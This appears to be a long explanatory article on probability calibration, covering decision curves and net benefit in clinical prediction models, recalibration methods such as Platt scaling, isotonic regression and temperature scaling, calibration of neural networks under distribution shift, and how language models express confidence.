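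Counting precursors alone does not lower the limit of 3/n. Suppose 3,000 trials produce 30 near misses and no disasters. The chance that a near miss becomes a disaster could be as high as 3/30, or 10%. Multiplying by the 1% of trials that have a near miss gives 1 in 1,000, the same as 3/3,000. Precursors help when engineers can create the dangerous condition on purpose, for instance by chilling seals on a test stand, and measure how often it leads to failure.

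A physical or statistical model can extend the estimate further, to conditions that no one has observed. Its predictions can be checked for common events, such as moderate erosion, but its estimate for a disaster depends on its assumptions. Such estimates can differ widely. Feynman's appendix reports that the manufacturer's engineers put the probability of a Shuttle main engine failure at 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at 1 in 300, and NASA's management at 1 in 100,000.

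Estimates made by the same method can sometimes be tested together. If an organisation assigns a 1 in 1,000 risk of failure to each of 10,000 unrelated operations, about ten should fail. If 60 fail, its estimates are too low on average, though no single operation could have shown this. If about ten fail, that supports its estimates of 1 in 1,000 but provides little evidence about a claim of 1 in 100,000 made by the same method.

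## Simulations of what miscalibration costs a decision

In a simulation, researchers set each patient's true risk instead of estimating it from outcomes. They can then distort a perfectly calibrated model's predictions by a chosen amount and count how many more wrong decisions follow. To compare the results, most medical researchers use net benefit, a measure of how good a set of decisions is.

### Net benefit and the decision curve

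For n patients and a risk threshold t,

net benefit = true positives/n − false positives/n × t/(1 − t).

True positives are treated patients who have the event, and false positives are treated patients who do not. The weight on false positives is the odds of the threshold, which equals the harm-to-benefit ratio H/B that sets the threshold. This weight is 1/9 at a threshold of 10% and 1 at 50%.

Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, work through an example with 100 men who have raised levels of prostate specific antigen. Of these men, 25 have high-grade cancer. A new blood marker is positive in 72 men, including 22 of the 25. A urologist who would do at most ten biopsies to find one such cancer has a threshold of 10%, which gives

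- biopsy for everyone: 25/100 − 75/100 × 1/9 = 0.167
- biopsy if the marker is positive: 22/100 − 50/100 × 1/9 = 0.164
- biopsy for no one: 0.

The marker spares 25 men a needless biopsy but misses three cancers. At this exchange rate, avoiding 25 needless biopsies is worth finding about 2.8 cancers, so the urologist should ignore the marker and biopsy everyone. A net benefit of 0.164 is equivalent to finding 164 cancers per 1,000 men with no needless biopsies.

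A decision curve repeats this calculation over a range of thresholds and plots the results. At 20%, the marker scores 0.095 and biopsying everyone scores 0.063, so the order is reversed. The two curves cross at about 11%, so the marker helps only people with a higher threshold. Treating no one always scores zero. Treating everyone scores well at low thresholds, falls to zero where the threshold equals the event rate, and is negative above it.

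Kerr, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the Clinical Impact of Risk Prediction Models With Decision Curves*, warn against picking the threshold with the highest net benefit, which people are tempted to do because decision curves usually slope downwards. They warn against it because the threshold has to come from the harms and benefits of treatment, and the data behind the curve contain no information about those. Net benefits from different populations are also hard to compare because even a perfect model's net benefit cannot exceed the event rate, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out. Dividing by the event rate gives the standardised net benefit, which has a maximum of 1.

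### Four kinds of miscalibration

Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, simulated a model with one predictor. Its values followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 in patients without the event and on one of six values from 0.25 to 4 in patients with it. These six values gave AUCs from 0.57 to 0.998. They combined each with event rates of 1%, 20% and 70% and simulated 500,000 patients per combination. They report 21 combinations, but the values they list make 18. Because they knew both curves, they could calculate each patient's true risk, and a model that predicts this risk is perfectly calibrated.

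They then distorted the predictions in four ways. Changing the calibration intercept made all the predictions too high or too low, and changing the slope made them too extreme or too moderate. These changes didn't affect the AUC, because the patients stayed in the same order. A model counted as harmful if its net benefit fell below that of treating everyone or treating no one.

The paper concentrates on an event rate of 20% and an AUC of 0.76. Its formulas give these net benefits per 1,000 patients:

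| | 10% threshold | 20% threshold | 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly calibrated | 126 | 77 | 14 |
| Too high (intercept −1) | 117 | 48 | −41 |
| Too low (intercept 1) | 103 | 48 | 4 |
| Too extreme (slope 0.25) | 105 | 73 | −10 |
| Too moderate (slope 2) | 118 | 76 | 3 |
| Treat everyone | 111 | 0 | −600 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every distortion lowers net benefit at every threshold. Predictions that are too high are harmful at the 50% threshold, which is above the event rate, and predictions that are too low are harmful at the 10% threshold, which is below it. Predictions that are too extreme are harmful at both. Predictions that are too moderate are never harmful, though at 50% they lose most of the calibrated model's gain. Van Calster and Vickers found the same pattern for the other AUCs and event rates.

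Distortions of this size occur in real models. The coronary artery model in Innsbruck and the malnutrition model at Mount Sinai both had intercepts close to −1, the value at which predicted odds are 2.7 times the true odds.

### Why the patterns arise

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, rewrites net benefit so that the explanation is easy to see:

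net benefit = share treated × (event rate among the treated − t)/(1 − t)

advantage over treating everyone = share untreated × (t − event rate among the untreated)/(1 − t).

So a model beats treating no one exactly when the event rate among the patients it selects is above the threshold, and it beats treating everyone exactly when the rate among those it leaves out is below the threshold.

When the predictions are too high and the threshold is 50%, everyone with a true risk above 27% gets a prediction above 50% and is treated. The extra patients lower the share of the treated group that has the event to 42%. This is below the threshold, so treating no one would have been better. At a threshold of 10%, the same model leaves out only patients whose true risk is below 4%. These patients should not be treated, so the model is better than treating everyone. Because this threshold is below the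 event rate, treating everyone is better than treating no one, so the model is better than both.

Predictions that are too low lead to undertreatment instead. At a threshold of 10%, patients with a true risk as high as 23% go untreated, and the event rate in the untreated group is 11%. At a threshold of 50%, the few patients doctors treat all have risks well above the threshold, so using the model is still better than treating no one.

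Predictions that are too extreme are too low at the bottom of the scale and too high at the top, which is the harmful direction at each end. Predictions that are too moderate err the other way, so patients selected at a high threshold have even higher risks than predicted, and patients left out at a low threshold have even lower ones. A model with overly moderate predictions misses opportunities, but its decisions move towards whichever default is better.

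Inflated predictions do less harm when the model discriminates better, because fewer patients have risks near the threshold. With an AUC of 0.76, the inflation moves 20% of all patients across the 50% threshold and lowers net benefit by 55 per 1,000. With an AUC of 0.92, the same inflation moves 9% of patients and lowers net benefit by 23, from 88 to 65, which is still far better than treating no one.

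Van Calster and Vickers also report that net benefit was less sensitive to miscalibration when the threshold was near the event rate. When the slope is wrong, the calibration curve crosses the diagonal near the event rate (at 28% when the slope is 0.25), so the predictions that decide who gets treated are nearly right. When predictions are all too low, the loss is slightly larger at the 20% threshold, which is the event rate, than at 10% (28 per 1,000 against 23). But at 20%, treating everyone and treating no one both have zero net benefit, and the calibrated model leads them by 77 per 1,000, so the miscalibrated model still does better than either. At 10%, the calibrated model leads treating everyone by only 15 per 1,000, which is less than the loss from miscalibration.

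### Why moderate calibration prevents harm

Moderate calibration, where the observed frequency matches each predicted probability, is enough to rule out this kind of harm at every threshold t. *A calibration hierarchy for risk models* (Van Calster, Nieboer and Steyerberg, 2015) announced a proof, and Hoessly's two equations give a short version. If the model is calibrated, each group of treated patients with the same prediction has an event rate equal to that prediction, which is at least t. The event rate among all treated patients is therefore also at least t, so the net benefit cannot be negative. Every untreated group has an event rate below t, so the model does at least as well as treating everyone. This holds on average, but in a small sample a calibrated model can still fall below one of the defaults by chance.

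Hoessly notes that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Forecaster C is badly miscalibrated but does no harm at a 30% threshold, because the event rate is 35% in the group selected for treatment using C's predictions and 5% in the other group.

### What the simulated patients leave out

Because Van Calster and Vickers distorted the predictions by changing the intercept and slope, their models always ranked patients correctly. They expected their conclusions to hold for calibration curves of other shapes, but left open what happens when a predicted risk is right on average but wrong for particular kinds of patient.

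Net benefit also assumes that every patient has the same harm and the same benefit from treatment. A decision curve for a whole population may not show the net benefit for patients with a particular threshold, such as older people who tolerate surgery badly, though people sometimes read it that way. Kerr and colleagues constructed an example in which a model had a net benefit of 0.196 at a 40% threshold in the whole population, but only 0.143 in the subgroup whose threshold was 40%. They recommend drawing a separate curve for each subgroup.

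The simulated doctors always do what the threshold implies. Vickers and colleagues concede that real doctors sometimes don't, for instance when an anxious doctor recommends a biopsy despite a low predicted risk. A simulation also cannot establish how often models in use are this badly miscalibrated, because that requires data from real patients.

### A testicular cancer model

Van Calster and Vickers added one such case, on surgery for testicular cancer that has spread. After chemotherapy, surgeons often remove lymph nodes at the back of the abdomen because they may still contain cancer or a tumour called a teratoma. The operation does no good if the nodes hold only benign tissue. Van Calster and Vickers used data from 150 patients at a hospital in Norway to build a model that predicts benign tissue from five variables, including the size of the remaining mass and how much it had shrunk.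 They tested it on 315 patients in Indiana.

The model's AUC fell from 0.85 in Norway to 0.77 in Indiana, where the calibration slope was 0.53, so the predictions were much too extreme. Benign tissue was also less common in Indiana (27% of patients) than in Norway (52%). At thresholds up to 15%, the model did worse than assuming everyone had benign tissue, and at thresholds between 65% and 90%, it did worse than assuming no one did. The simulations predict this pattern for a slope below 1.

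The upper of the two harmful ranges matters more because sensible thresholds are likely to lie there. The model predicts the probability of benign tissue, so acting on a high prediction means sparing the patient an operation. Leaving cancer behind is presumably much worse than operating needlessly, and someone who thinks it nine times as bad would skip surgery only above a 90% chance of benign tissue. In the upper range, operating on everyone would have been better than using the model.

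After Van Calster and Vickers recalibrated the model with its calibration curve, its net benefit no longer fell below either default. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they drew the curve and measured net benefit on the same 315 patients. When a model matches the observed frequencies in a sample, its net benefit can hardly fall below either default in that sample. Only about 85 of the patients had benign tissue, well short of the 200 that Van Calster's group later recommended for drawing such a curve.

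Published tests of other models show the same patterns, including a British test of the Framingham heart-risk score. In one group of men, 40.7% had prostate cancer. One model underestimated risk below 40.7% and was harmful at some thresholds in that range. Another overestimated risk above 40.7% and was harmful in that range.

Kawasaki disease is an inflammation of the blood vessels that can damage the arteries of the heart. A newer paper, *Development and validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, describes a model that predicts large coronary aneurysms in patients with the disease. Its training data contained extra copies of the rare aneurysm cases, so it predicted nearly 19 times as many aneurysms as occurred. Adjusting the intercept corrected the total and cut the Brier score from 0.201 to 0.022. However, the highest predictions were still too high, and above a threshold of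 28%, using the model was no better than treating no one.

### Recalibrating for one threshold

Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021) argue in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* that miscalibration is also harmful when a model beats both defaults but could do much better. At a 20% threshold, the inflated model beats both defaults by 48 per 1,000, so its miscalibration is not harmful under the usual definition. Without miscalibration, however, its lead would be 77 per 1,000, more than a third of which is lost. The objection seems right, since a hospital that can recalibrate a model has a better alternative than either default.

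Mishra and colleagues proved that a model that ranks patients correctly has the highest net benefit any recalibration can achieve at a threshold if and only if it is calibrated at that threshold. Ordinary logistic recalibration fits one intercept and one slope to all patients, weighted equally. If the miscalibration has a more complicated shape, the fit may be good in the range where most patients' predicted risks lie but poor at the threshold.

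They proposed two alternatives. Weighted recalibration gives more weight to patients whose estimated event rate is close to the threshold. Constrained recalibration first tries every possible cut-off on the old predictions to find the highest achievable net benefit. It then chooses the best-fitting intercept and slope among those whose net benefit is within one standard error of that maximum.

They compared the methods in simulations with a threshold of 30%. They repeated each simulation 500 times and measured the results on a million new patients. The table gives the standardised net benefit when they recalibrated on 5,000 patients.

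| Original miscalibration | Before | Ordinary | Weighted | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low near the threshold, too high elsewhere | 0.430 | 0.455 | 0.503 | 0.504 |
| Too low everywhere | 0.475 | 0.511 | 0.523 | 0.524 |
| Too high near the threshold, too low far from it | 0.440 | 0.458 | 0.484 | 0.488 |
| Too high everywhere | 0.282 | 0.413 | 0.421 | 0.435 |

When the error had the same direction everywhere, ordinary recalibration achieved most of the possible gain, but when the direction changed, the targeted methods gained two to three times as much as ordinary recalibration. With only 500 patients, weighted recalibration was hardly better than ordinary recalibration, because it uses equal weights when there are too few data near the threshold.

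In exchange, the targeted methods are less well calibrated away from the threshold. This is reasonable for a guideline with one agreed threshold, but not for a calculator whose users have different thresholds. It also weakens the "no surprises" guarantee, since a hospital that adds up the predictions to plan its budget needs them to be calibrated across the whole range.

*Cost-Aware Calibration of Classifiers* accounts for harm differently, by penalizing predictions that are too low more heavily than those that are too high, or the reverse. If the penalty for underprediction is five times as large, its method repeatedly resamples the data, estimates each patient's risk from each resample, and targets roughly the 83rd percentile of those estimates instead of the middle. This deliberately inflates the predictions, so a doctor whose threshold already reflects the harm of a missed case would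 count that harm twice.

Mishra and colleagues also tried their methods on an American calculator of ten-year cardiovascular risk, which guidelines paired with a 7.5% threshold for prescribing statins. Among 4,830 people in a multi-ethnic study, ordinary recalibration came close to the maximum net benefit, so a targeted method could add little. Among the 538 Black men, the average predicted risk was 12.5%, but the event rate was 7.1%. After correction for fitting and testing on the same data, the standardised net benefit for these men was 0.165 with ordinary recalibration, 0.211 with the constrained method and 0.295 with the weighted method. However, the 95% confidence interval for the weighted method ran from 0.013 to 0.577, and the intervals for all three methods overlapped almost completely. Only about 38 of these men had an event, too few to show which method is best.

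None of the three corrections explains why the calculator overestimated these men's risk. *Against reflexive recalibration* criticises researchers who adjust a model without asking what caused the error. Mishra and colleagues also advise looking for the cause first, because it may be a problem, such as faulty measurement, that is better fixed at its source. A researcher running a simulation introduces the error and knows it won't change, but a correction fitted to a hospital's patients this year may be wrong next year if the cause of the error changes.

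## How neural networks perform in calibration experiments

To test whether a correction to a neural network's probabilities still works after conditions change, researchers fit the correction on one set of images, then measure calibration on images with added fog or from another hospital's scanner. The correction usually works on images similar to the original set but often fails on the changed ones.

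### From scores to probabilities

A classifier's last layer produces a score for each possible answer, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

probability of class k = exp(z_k) / (sum of exp(z) over all classes)

Suppose a network that sorts skin lesions into three types gives one image the logits 4, 2 and 1. Softmax takes their exponentials, 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and divides each by their sum, which gives probabilities of 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. Softmax ensures that the probabilities add up to 100%, but whether they match observed frequencies depends on the training.

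Training lowers the network's log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so with unlimited data the probabilities with the best possible score would be calibrated. Real training sets are limited, and a large network can learn to classify nearly every training image correctly. After that, it can reduce the training loss only by becoming more confident.

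A two-class network might classify all its training images correctly but only 90% of new ones, with the same confidence on every image. Raising that confidence from 90% to 99% would cut the average training loss from 0.105 to 0.010. On new images, the average loss would rise from 0.33 to 0.47, because the loss on each wrong answer would rise from 2.3 to 4.6.

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that a 110-layer network became more accurate but less well calibrated late in training. The network was trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. Its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its log loss rose. Deeper and wider networks had a higher expected calibration error (ECE), as did networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Guo and colleagues did not claim that these features cause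 miscalibration.

One countermeasure is label smoothing, which trains the network towards a target of about 95% for the correct answer instead of 100%. Another, entropy regularisation, rewards the network for spreading probability more evenly across the possible answers. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, found that using both gave the best-calibrated probabilities before recalibration on most of their eight tasks. Once they recalibrated the networks after training, no training method was consistently better than ordinary log loss. ICLR Blogposts cites work in which label smoothing made confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, which may be a drawback for anyone who wants to refer doubtful cases to an expert.

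### Four ways to recalibrate

All four methods use held-out cases, meaning labelled cases that played no part in training.

Platt scaling fits a logistic regression to a score z:

corrected probability = 1/(1 + exp(−(a × z + b)))

The analyst chooses a and b to minimise the log loss on the held-out cases, then applies the formula to every new score. John Platt devised this method for classifiers that produce a score but no probability. When z is the log-odds of a prediction, the method is the same as the logistic recalibration that Liou and colleagues applied to the malnutrition model. It assumes that the right correction follows the formula's S-shaped curve, and it keeps the cases in the same order as long as a is positive. Because the method estimates only two numbers, a few hundred cases can be enough if they include about 100 with the event and 100 without.

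Isotonic regression assumes only that the observed frequency never falls as the score rises. The analyst lists the outcomes of the held-out cases in order of increasing score, say 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Wherever a value is higher than the next, the analyst merges the two into a block and gives every case in it the block's average outcome, repeating this until no value is higher than the next. Here the second, third and fourth cases merge, which gives 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 1, 1. Some cases become tied, but their order never reverses.

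The example also shows the weakness of isotonic regression, which produced predictions of 0% and 100% from only six cases. In a 2005 comparison by Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana, Platt scaling did better when there were fewer than roughly 200 to 1,000 held-out cases, and isotonic regression did at least as well when there were more. Gopalan and colleagues have since proved that, with enough data, isotonic regression's single set of corrected predictions does nearly as well as the best order-preserving correction on every proper scoring rule.

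Histogram binning sorts held-out predictions into bins and replaces every later prediction with the observed frequency in its bin. It assumes that cases in the same bin have about the same risk. It gives many cases the same probability and can reverse the order of two bins if the one with higher predictions happens to have the lower observed frequency. With 1,000 cases in ten equal bins, a frequency near 50% has a standard error of five percentage points, so binning needs thousands of cases to be precise.

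Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. A temperature above 1 lowers the network's confidence, and one below 1 raises it. To see how the analyst finds T, suppose that 1,000 held-out lesions all have the logits 4, 2 and 1, and that 630 are of the first type, 230 of the second and 140 of the third.

| T | Probabilities | Average log loss |
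|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84%, 11%, 4% | 1.050 |
| 1.5 | 71%, 19%, 10% | 0.922 |
| 2 | 63%, 23%, 14% | 0.904 |
| 3 | 53%, 27%, 20% | 0.925 |

The loss is lowest at T = 2, where the probabilities match the observed frequencies. The match is rarely this good on real images, because the network produces many different logits and a single temperature rescales them all. The method assumes the network's confidence is off by the same factor everywhere. Its advantage is that estimating a single number takes little data.

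Temperature scaling never changes which class has the highest probability, so accuracy stays the same. For a yes-or-no event, it also preserves the ranking of cases by predicted probability. But with three or more classes, it can change which of two images has the higher confidence. For example, an image with logits of 2, 0 and 0 has a confidence of 79%, and one with logits of 1, 0 and −9 has a confidence of 73%. At a temperature of 2, these become 58% and 62%. A hospital that refers the images with the lowest confidence to a doctor might refer different ones after temperature scaling.

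For a yes-or-no event, temperature scaling changes the calibration slope but not the intercept, so a prediction of 50% stays at 50%. It therefore could not have corrected the malnutrition model's predictions of 50%, which should have been about 24%.

### Results on familiar images

Guo and colleagues compared the methods on photographs and text. The table shows the ECE in percentage points for some of their networks. LeNet-5 is a small, older design.

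| | Before | Temperature | Binning | Isotonic | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-100 | 4.9 | 2.0 | 6.5 | 2.4 | 13.2 |
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 16.5 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 5.0 | 25.5 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 5.5 | 1.9 | 4.4 | 4.8 | did not converge |
| TreeLSTM, film reviews (2 categories) | 6.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

Matrix scaling generalises temperature scaling by letting every logit affect every corrected logit. With 100 categories, it has 10,100 numbers to estimate. Guo and colleagues had 5,000 held-out images, so the correction fitted chance patterns and made calibration worse. A single temperature worked well because most of the error was general overconfidence.

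The paper described modern networks as overconfident, which was true of the networks of 2017. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image models from 16 families. Some of the newest and most accurate models were also among the best calibrated, notably Vision Transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches instead of scanning it with small filters as convolutional networks do. More training data did not explain the difference. In one convolutional family, pretraining on 300 million images instead of 1.3 million left the ECE after temperature scaling at 1.85 points.

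Minderer and colleagues also asked whether a user should prefer the better-calibrated of two models or the more accurate one. They compared a model whose ECE was 0.9 points lower with one whose error rate was eight points lower, and let both decline to answer for a fixed penalty. The more accurate model had the lower total penalty unless the models declined more than 70% of the images. This is unsurprising because the difference in error rate was much larger than the difference in ECE, but other pairs of models gave the same result.

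*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that the direction of the error had changed again, with several newer networks underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 9.4 points, while an older Vision Transformer was right 81.8% of the time and had an ECE of 3.8 points. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE to 1.6 points for ConvNeXt and 2.1 points for the Vision Transformer. On four medical datasets, the convolutional networks were better calibrated than the transformers, so calibration rankings on everyday photographs are a poor guide to rankings on medical images.

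Medical networks can be underconfident too. In *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026), which studies images of cervical cells, two of three networks had a fitted temperature of about 0.25. This was the lowest value the search allowed, so the best temperature may have been lower. In a two-class task, a temperature of 0.25 would turn a confidence of 60% into 84%. The networks were probably underconfident because rare classes appeared more often in training than they normally occur. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) cites an earlier study by the same team in which temperature scaling cut the ECE on such images by 85% to 95%.

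### When the images change

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested whether such corrections still work under distribution shift. They fitted the temperature on clean photographs, then distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths. They also randomly scrambled some of the inputs to a model that predicts clicks on advertisements. The table gives the median ECE across test conditions, in percentage points, and the upper quartile, which a quarter of the conditions exceeded.

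| | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, median | 12.7 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, upper quartile | 28.8 | 18.0 | 11.0 |
| ImageNet photographs, median | 10.2 | 7.2 | 3.2 |
| ImageNet photographs, upper quartile | 16.4 | 12.9 | 5.3 |
| Advertisement clicks, median | 9.7 | 11.3 | 10.0 |
| Advertisement clicks, upper quartile | 13.5 | 14.9 | 14.1 |

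On photographs the old temperature was better than nothing, but it left large errors under strong distortion. On advertisements it did harm.

A calculation with two hypothetical two-class networks shows how both can happen. Each network has the same confidence on every image in a given condition.

| | Overconfident network | Underconfident network |
|---|---|---|
| Old images: confidence, accuracy | 95%, 90% | 80%, 90% |
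| Temperature fitted on old images | 1.34 | 0.63 |
| New images: confidence, accuracy | 88%, 70% | 75%, 75% |
| New images: confidence after the old correction | 82% | 85% |

Accuracy usually falls faster than confidence when images change. The first network's correction lowers its confidence, but not by enough. The second network's underconfidence happened to offset the faster fall in accuracy, so correcting it leaves the network's confidence ten points too high.

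Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling can worsen a network's calibration on heavily distorted photographs. It raised the expected calibration error of EVA, a recent transformer, by 1.8 points at the second-highest distortion strength and 3.4 points at the highest. Temperature scaling still improved ConvNeXt's calibration on a newly collected set of ordinary photographs, but not on photographs chosen because an older network had misclassified them. After the team retrained the networks on skin images, even the modern ones became worse calibrated as distortion increased, although their calibration had been stable on everyday photographs.

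If a model is already well calibrated on the data used to fit a correction, that correction may help little on new data. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) tests blood cell classifiers on images from new scanners. On the original images, the expected calibration error (ECE) was only 0.4 points, so the fitted temperature was close to 1 and barely changed the probabilities. On images from the new scanners, the ECE was 34.8 points without this temperature correction and 31.5 with it. Refitting the temperature on labelled images from the new scanners lowered the ECE to 7.0 points, and 32 labelled images were enough to get within two points of that.

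Satellite models show the same failure. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), models pretrained on satellite images had an average ECE of 40.0 points under heavy simulated cloud without temperature scaling, and 40.3 with a temperature fitted on clear images. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tests systems that locate objects around a car, and found standard recalibration little better than none when the sensor data were corrupted. Versions that also accounted for how closely an input resembled the calibration data did better. Roschewitz and colleagues got mixed results from a similar idea, with large gains on mammograms from new scanners, little effect on many other tasks and some harm on tissue slides.

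A hospital cannot choose a calibration method just by checking which one works best on its old data. *MVC-Bench* (2026) ranked seven calibration methods for medical models that combine images and text, once on familiar data and once on outside data. The two rankings agreed only weakly, and for most models on retinal images they were unrelated or tended to be reversed.

Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks, four of them medical, and tested them on real changes of scanner, place or population. The most useful remedy in the study was to add photographs of textures, unrelated to the tasks, to the held-out images before fitting the temperature. They added about one texture for every ten images and labelled it as equally likely to belong to every class. This improved calibration on the changed images in all eight tasks, but often worsened it on familiar images. The temperature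 is the only number fitted, and the textures can only push it up, which lowers confidence on every image. The method therefore suits cases where conditions are expected to change for the worse.

### What ensembles add

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks, usually trained from different random starting points. If three networks give a lesion a 95%, 90% and 40% chance of being malignant, the ensemble gives it 75%. The networks' predictions tend to differ more on unfamiliar images, so the ensemble can become less confident on those images even if nobody anticipated them, whereas a temperature fitted in advance stays the same.

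In the experiments by Ovadia and colleagues, ensembles of ten networks did best on distorted photographs, and five networks gave most of the benefit. On advertising data, an ensemble did not lower the ECE but did improve the Brier score. Roschewitz and colleagues found that ensembles of only three networks were better calibrated than single networks under real changes in the data, and that ensembles of networks pretrained on very large datasets were the best calibrated.

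They also compared recalibrating each network before averaging with recalibrating the ensemble afterwards. Recalibrating each network first worked better on changed images, while recalibrating the ensemble was usually better on familiar ones. This is probably because averaging calibrated networks that disagree makes the ensemble slightly underconfident on familiar images, which offsets some of its overconfidence on changed ones. Adding textures to the calibration data often made ensembles worse, perhaps because it lowered their confidence a second time.

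*Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* points out that recalibrating the networks before averaging their probabilities can also change the ensemble's answer. If two networks give "malignant" 90% and 20%, the average is 55%. If recalibration lowers the first to 75% and leaves the second alone, the average falls to 47.5% and the answer becomes "benign". A hospital that recalibrates first has to test the ensemble's accuracy again.

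Ensembles improve calibration less outside ordinary classification. *Rethinking Post-Hoc Calibration in Semantic Segmentation* (2026) tests networks that label every pixel of a street scene. Ensembles labelled distorted scenes more accurately but did not reliably fix calibration. In *Beyond Accuracy*, ensembles helped only partly with satellite images. An ensemble of five also takes about five times as much computing as one network, which matters more in a car than in a laboratory.

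### From a benchmark to a system in use

Most of these benchmarks measure confidence in the top answer, while a doctor usually needs the probability of a particular disease. The difference matters when the disease becomes more or less common. Suppose the share of patients with the disease falls from 20% to 5%, but the disease looks the same on an X-ray. The odds of disease for any given image fall to about a fifth of what they were, so a correct prediction of 50% should become 17%. Platt scaling can make this change by adjusting b, but temperature scaling cannot.

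*When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) addresses the doctor's question more directly. It fits one temperature per disease on a collection of chest X-rays and tests these temperatures on X-rays from another hospital. It also examines confident false alarms separately from confident misses, in which the network gave a probability of 10% or less to a disease the patient had.

In driving systems, a detector attaches confidence only to the objects it reports, so a pedestrian it misses does not appear in a calibration curve of its detections. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes one study in which a detector's errors on new data were mostly missed objects, and another in which isotonic regression improved calibration in fog but the detector still located objects less well. Neither study's method guarantees a limit on the share of objects missed in new conditions.

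Many benchmarks distort images with software, which makes the strength of the distortion easy to control but may not reproduce the effects of real fog or a real scanner. Even a benchmark that uses real changes in images covers only the hospitals and devices in its data. It can show that a network calibrated on old images may not stay calibrated on new ones, but it can't measure the calibration error at a hospital outside the test.

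That hospital needs its own labelled images. The blood-cell experiment suggests that 32 images may be enough to choose a better temperature, but they are too few to confirm that the result is safe. If the network is right 80% of the time, its accuracy measured on 32 images has a standard error of about seven percentage points.

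## How well language models state their own confidence

The last layer of an image classifier computes a probability for each class. The last layer of a language model does the same for tokens, which are words and word fragments. But users usually want the probability that the finished answer is right, and there are four main ways to estimate it.

### Four ways to get a number

Token probabilities are the most direct source for a language model's confidence. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the token "C" can serve as the predicted probability that C is correct. On an open question, a token's probability also depends on how the model words its answer. A model asked for the capital of Australia might give 60% to "Canberra" and 38% to "The", the start of "The capital is Canberra", although it would almost never name another city. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*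 (2026), a survey, describes a method from a 2022 paper by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues that avoids this problem. The researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads off the probability of the token "True".

A stated percentage is simpler to obtain. The user asks how likely the answer is to be correct, so the question defines the event. This works even with commercial models whose makers hide the token probabilities. But the percentage is also generated text. The position paper *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that a model learns how people express confidence without learning how often they are right when they do. For example, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with three to nine billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they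 are right or wrong. It also finds that these models' token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones better than the stated confidence does.

Agreement is the share of repeated answers that match. If a model gives the same answer seven times out of ten, the estimated chance that it will give that answer again is 70%. The answer has the same chance of being right only if the model's answers vary as much as its knowledge warrants. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it ten times out of ten. An estimate from ten samples is also imprecise, with a standard error of up to 16 percentage points.

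A trained probe is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that predicts from the network's internal activations whether an answer is right. Researchers fit it on answers they have already marked, so its probabilities apply to similar answers and can be wrong for new kinds of question. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that such probes were well calibrated, but that the direction they read in the activations was essentially unrelated to the direction that governs the stated percentage. The cosine between them was below 0.04, and two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The paper's method reads the probe's estimate and shifts the activations until the stated percentage matches it. This lowered calibration error in every model tested, but it requires access to the model's internals,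 which most users of commercial models don't have.

### What post-training changes

Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that large pretrained models were often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI found the same for GPT-4 a year later, but only before post-training, the stage in which developers train a model to follow instructions and give preferred answers. On a multiple-choice test, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the model's probabilities for answers A, B, C and D rose from 0.7 percentage points before post-training to 7.4 after.

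In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute the good calibration of language models after pretraining to the log loss used to train them. If scaling a group of a model's probabilities up or down would lower this loss, training has not finished, because a large network can easily learn that rescaling.

Reinforcement learning, a common part of post-training, has no such effect when the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose everything a model has learned supports answer A with 60% probability and B with 40%. Log loss is lowest when the model gives them 60% and 40%. But a model that answers A a share s of the time earns an average reward of

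0.6s + 0.4(1 − s) = 0.4 + 0.2s,

which is highest when s is 1. Training therefore pushes the probability of the token "A" towards 100%, although A is still right only 60% of the time. Agreement across repeated answers rises to 100% with it.

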